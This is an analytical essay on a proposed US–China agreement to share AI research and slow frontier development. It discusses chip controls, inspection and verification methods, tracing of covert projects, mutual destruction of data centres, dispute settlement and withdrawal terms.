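The size of the gap in chips affects what each country would get from sharing research. Suppose the United States has ten times as many chips as China, and its secret methods get three times as much out of each chip, giving it a thirtyfold advantage. If both countries publish everything, the advantage falls to tenfold, because China gets the methods but not the chips. With a hundredfold lead in chips, publication would reduce the advantage from 300-fold to 100-fold. Strict chip controls would therefore make it safer for the United States to share its methods, but each new control also gives Chinese officials a reason to think the United States wants to keep China permanently behind.

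The United States would get fewer useful methods in return. Chinese companies have had strong reasons to find ways of doing more with fewer chips, and some of what they know would help American companies, but they already publish much of it. The United States would mainly learn how many chips China has, where they are, and whether Chinese developers take precautions. Giving this information would hurt China, because an accurate list of chips would expose smuggled ones and might help the US government cut off the supply.

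A workable exchange might be for the United States to relax some chip controls in return for inspections in China, without sharing its training recipes. It could stop selling chips if the inspections stopped. But relaxing the controls would give up part of the advantage that IFP wants to extend, so the US government would have to value the inspections highly.

The AI Futures Project expects China to accept its plan. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the reasoning, Chinese leaders share American worries about the speed of AI and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts this. China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and its leaders may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI is about to ruin them. If so, they might see little need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

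One of the plan's authors accepted that this would weaken the case for China to sign, but replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up. That is true, but it also means the two governments may never want a deal at the same time. Similarly, in Stafford and Trager's model of a technology race, both sides accept a bargain only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

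Kokotajlo now thinks the plan relied too much on a bargain with China at the start. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should perhaps regulate its own companies first and seek a deal only if China then raced ahead. He suggested that developers might have to limit research and training to 20% of their computing power and use the rest to serve customers. They now use perhaps half for research. He guesses that the limit would slow AI progress by 25 to 50%. He thinks China would catch up only a little, because many Chinese advances copy American ones. This approach would postpone the problem of trust, but its success depends on how much Chinese companies could discover by themselves.

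### What inspectors would have to establish

An agreement to share research would need more verification than a simple limit on training. Each country would have to show that its declared data centres were used only for the work it reported, that its companies had disclosed all the required research, and that it had no covert project.

| What a country must show | What inspectors could do now | What is still missing |
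|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres do only what it reports | Visit sites, read records, question staff | Tested equipment that checks the work without exposing secrets |
| Companies have disclosed all the required research | Compare experiments with computing records, try to repeat results, question staff | A reliable way to find ideas that needed little computing power |
| It has no covert project | Trace chip sales, study satellite images, use spies | Confidence that nobody has hidden smuggled chips or small sites |

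Inspectors are closest to being able to check declared data centres. They could do so today with enough people and access, but neither government would enjoy having the other's officials read its companies' files. IFP describes several technologies that would reveal less:

- Meters could record how much power a data centre draws. Training usually uses more power than serving customers and produces large, synchronized peaks.
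- Special hardware in AI chips could confirm facts about the work they do without revealing the rest.
- Inspectors' machines could repeat a small random sample of the work and compare the results with the data centre's records.
- A trusted AI system could read the secret files, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

With the sampling method, inspectors don't have to repeat every task. If they repeat 1% of a data centre's tasks, chosen at random, a company that falsifies the records of 100 tasks has a 63% chance of being caught, and one that falsifies 300 has a 95% chance. But this works only for tasks that appear in the records, so inspectors also need to know that the records cover every chip.

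None of these technologies is ready. IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them. A company could also try to make its training look like the ordinary work of serving customers, and nobody yet knows how well power meters would detect this. Astral Codex Ten estimates that developing the technologies would take one to two years, while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects it to take a "few years". The Oxford initiative adds that some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would need large investments. Money may not be the main obstacle, since the AI Futures Project puts the initial equipment at less than $10 billion and the later cost at 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

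Checking that a company has disclosed all its research is much harder. The best starting point is to account for its computing power. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the disclosed experiments should add up to that total. But a discrepancy of only 1% would leave 720,000 chip-hours unexplained, equal to 1,000 chips running all month, which is enough to test a lot of new ideas. Inspectors could also follow a published recipe on a small scale to see whether it works as well as the company reports. This would expose a recipe that left out an essential step, as BASF's ammonia patent did, unless the missing step mattered only at full scale.

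Meters cannot detect an idea that a researcher worked out on paper, or show that an explanation is honest. IFP suggests that it may be impossible, even in principle, to verify compliance with a rule that allows a certain kind of training only if it aims to make models safer, because the same computation can serve different purposes. A duty to share only safety research would face the same problem. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and the written records that large teams find it difficult to work without.

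How often inspectors check also matters. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if auditors visit once a month, a company can do what it likes between visits. Under his group's plan, the public would see the logs as the work happened, so the response could be much faster. Confidential inspectors could get a similar benefit by staying on site permanently, although far fewer people would be watching for something odd.

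### Covert projects

The AI Futures Project proposes finding covert projects by tracing chips from the few factories that make them, using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, most of which are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. The group also considered a scenario in which China builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric dam. It concluded that a project with the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to reach runaway improvement.

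This estimate depends heavily on how quickly methods improve. A covert project with 1.5% of the chips would have about one sixty-sixth of the declared sites' computing power. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, the covert project could match what the declared sites can train today in a little under four years. If it falls tenfold a year, which IFP considers possible, the project would need less than two years. Matching today's models is easier than achieving runaway improvement, and the plan would also slow the search for new methods. But publication would give the covert project every improvement without its having to do the research, which makes the missing 1.5% more dangerous.

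Kokotajlo answers that the declared projects would still be far ahead of any secret one. He told 80,000 Hours that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the large ones could do it in a few months, so the present situation is even more frightening than the agreement. That is a good reason to want some agreement but a weaker one to require publication, because governments could trace chips just as carefully while keeping the methods secret.

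Confidential sharing would protect the United States and China from terrorists and smaller countries much better than from each other. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader proposed that American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories while both governments stopped new methods from reaching anyone else. Another pointed out that these two governments are the best able to run a covert project. Both would know about any extremely efficient method that was discovered, and either could use it in secret.

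Intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking. IFP wants American agencies to look for foreign computing power with satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, informants and records of chip sales. Governments have relied on similar methods to check compliance with nuclear treaties. The search would also have to extend beyond the United States and China, since developers from both countries use many chips abroad.

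### Destroying each other's data centres

Inspectors can report a violation but can't stop it, so the AI Futures Project would give the United States and China each the power to destroy the data centres the other builds after signing, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Then, if the agreement collapsed, neither country could use several years' worth of new chips to race faster than before.

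Kokotajlo described two ways to do this and would use both. Designers could make new chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. Each country could also build its new data centres where the other could seize them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The owners would probably destroy the chips before a rival could capture them. He thinks seizing such a data centre would be less likely to start a war than a missile strike on one near Washington, and that the host countries would want money or influence in return. The idea resembles the 1946 proposal by Acheson and Lilienthal's committee to spread atomic plants around the world. The committee hoped that if one country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have theirs, whereas here both sides would lose their data centres.

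Carrying out the threat is meant to hurt the country that does it, so that nobody uses it in a dispute over tariffs. But a country that destroys its rival's data centres has to expect to lose its own, in an economy that increasingly depends on AI. If that loss did it 10 units of harm and a disaster did it 100, it should act only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10%. A rival whose project carried a 5% risk could then go ahead without much fear. The researcher Tom Davidson has similarly objected that the threat may be weaker than nuclear deterrence because a country might accept a violation to protect its own economy.

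Kokotajlo conceded to 80,000 Hours that an American president might claim new safety research had made superintelligence safe, and that other countries might doubt the claim, but not enough to destroy everything. He still thinks this would be better than the current race, because everyone would have had several more years to study the evidence. He worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

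The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear signal. Radar can detect missiles, but the warning about AI might be a disagreement among experts over whether a training run is dangerous. A country that depends less on AI than the other might decide it would gain if both lost their data centres, or one leader might be reckless. These are serious problems for a system that both governments would have to accept without knowing who would be in charge in ten years.

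Davidson would instead ban new data centres and let companies keep improving their methods. A country that broke the agreement would then need time to build more chips. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own plan, partly because nobody can "uninvent algorithms". This is also a reason against publishing algorithms.

### Who decides what to prohibit

The two countries would need a way to settle disputes about what is too dangerous before either threatened to destroy anything. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is incomplete because it explains in detail how governments would see what computers are doing and how each could cripple the other, but has almost nothing about how they would decide which research to ban. In the scenario's example of models that learn while in use, the two presidents argue and threaten until they reach a compromise. The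 general rule is that a practice gets banned if most countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe.

The critic replies that countries make agreements largely to avoid settling every dispute by strength, and cites the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing what steps would come between a complaint and mutual destruction. A dispute procedure may also be hard to add, because one that suits the United States will tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

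One author answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought its choice was best, but would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. Even without one, the author argued, open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation, in which governments know less and have no agreement. The critic responded that the lack of structure would itself discourage governments from signing.

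The critic is more convincing on adoption, although the trade example is less encouraging than it sounds. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges. A written procedure doesn't bind a powerful country that no longer wants it, but it can still settle smaller disputes before they build up.

Much would depend on what happens when the two main parties disagree. If every new method needed approval from both, either could hold back the other's industry. If both had to agree to ban a method, a country could continue with anything it liked. A possible compromise would let either government suspend a method for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while a joint panel studied it, and would limit how often each could do so. The presidents would still have to bargain over the final decision, but they would have evidence and a deadline.

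The two countries could also agree on some limits in advance. IFP recommends that they use their new AI dialogue to develop common guidelines for AI systems that do AI research. Its proposed American guidelines include thresholds for unacceptable risk and commitments to take a particular step when a model reaches one. American and Chinese companies set some precedent by signing voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Common thresholds would narrow an argument about whether a model had passed one, though they would not resolve it.

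### Leaving after the research has spread

Any agreement also has to let its members leave, or few would join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how withdrawal could work under a cap on the computing power used in training. It surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them lists conditions that would end the whole treaty, and their exit terms mostly cover withdrawal by a single country.

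Finke recommends a fixed first period during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. Members would then raise the cap in steps. A country could withdraw early only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. The notice period is that short so members could respond if an outsider was catching up, since the fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months. Most agreements require longer notice; four months is at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Other members may also dispute a withdrawal. For example, the UN still does not recognize North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

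Under a computing cap, notice gives the remaining members time to prepare, because a country that leaves has to build or assemble more chips before it can pass the limit. But a country that leaves an agreement to share research keeps all the methods it has received. If the United States had shared everything for two years and China then gave notice, the United States could stop sharing that day and spend four months adding chips, but it could not restore the lead it had before the agreement.

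Countries could be most tempted to leave early in the agreement. If every company had to disclose its existing secrets on the first day, a country that was behind would get years of research at once and only new discoveries after that. Negotiators could reduce the temptation by starting with new research and releasing the older secrets slowly, as Baruch proposed for atomic knowledge. China might object, as the Soviet Union did, that the United States would keep its advantage until the end.

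A fixed end date creates another problem. Finke warns that developers who expect a cap to expire will use the time to prepare for faster work afterwards. If developers had to share their research, they would also have a reason to postpone promising experiments until the requirement ended. An agreement that lasted until its members chose to end it would avoid this problem, but governments might be less willing to sign it.

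The AI Futures Project itself expects such an agreement to be fragile. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's authors individually give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Together these figures imply a roughly 2 to 8% chance that the countries sign an agreement and it is still healthy a decade later. Friedman objects that a plan can't be tested by assuming the political change it needs. A government that took the 48% estimate seriously would want to start by sharing whatever it would least regret having shared if the agreement failed.

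### Preparing verification before an agreement

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP considers the danger uncertain but serious enough to prepare for. It doesn't recommend a slowdown now, but it warns that without better verification, governments wanting a reliable agreement would have to choose crude measures, such as mass inspections or closing data centres.

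Its main proposal is a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The consortium would decide what inspectors need to verify, pay for research and give engineers hardware to test. A prototype cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is too much for most university laboratories but very little for the companies involved. The consortium would also coordinate building a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

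IFP also wants competitions in which people try to cheat. Teams would receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements, such as one to serve customers but not train models. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This would probably reveal weaknesses that a friendly test would miss, although IFP admits that no competition can match what a powerful state would try. Two federal research agencies would pay for earlier-stage work. IFP compares this to Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear tests after the partial test ban of 1963.

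The United States could do most of this work alone, and the work would be useful even without a treaty. For example, companies could use the same tools to prove to each other that they had excluded dangerous virology data from training. But the programme is mostly about computing, so even if it succeeded, inspectors would struggle to tell whether a company had disclosed all its research.

Chinese officials might also distrust equipment that the US government had helped to design. IFP recognizes this risk but thinks that, at first, speed matters more than foreign approval. It suggests that the two governments begin discussing which technologies they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other directly or use a third party. It also wants the international network of AI institutes to work with similar bodies outside the network, including China's. Joint testing would let Chinese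 engineers look for hidden weaknesses before their government had to rely on the equipment, without needing to see an American training recipe.
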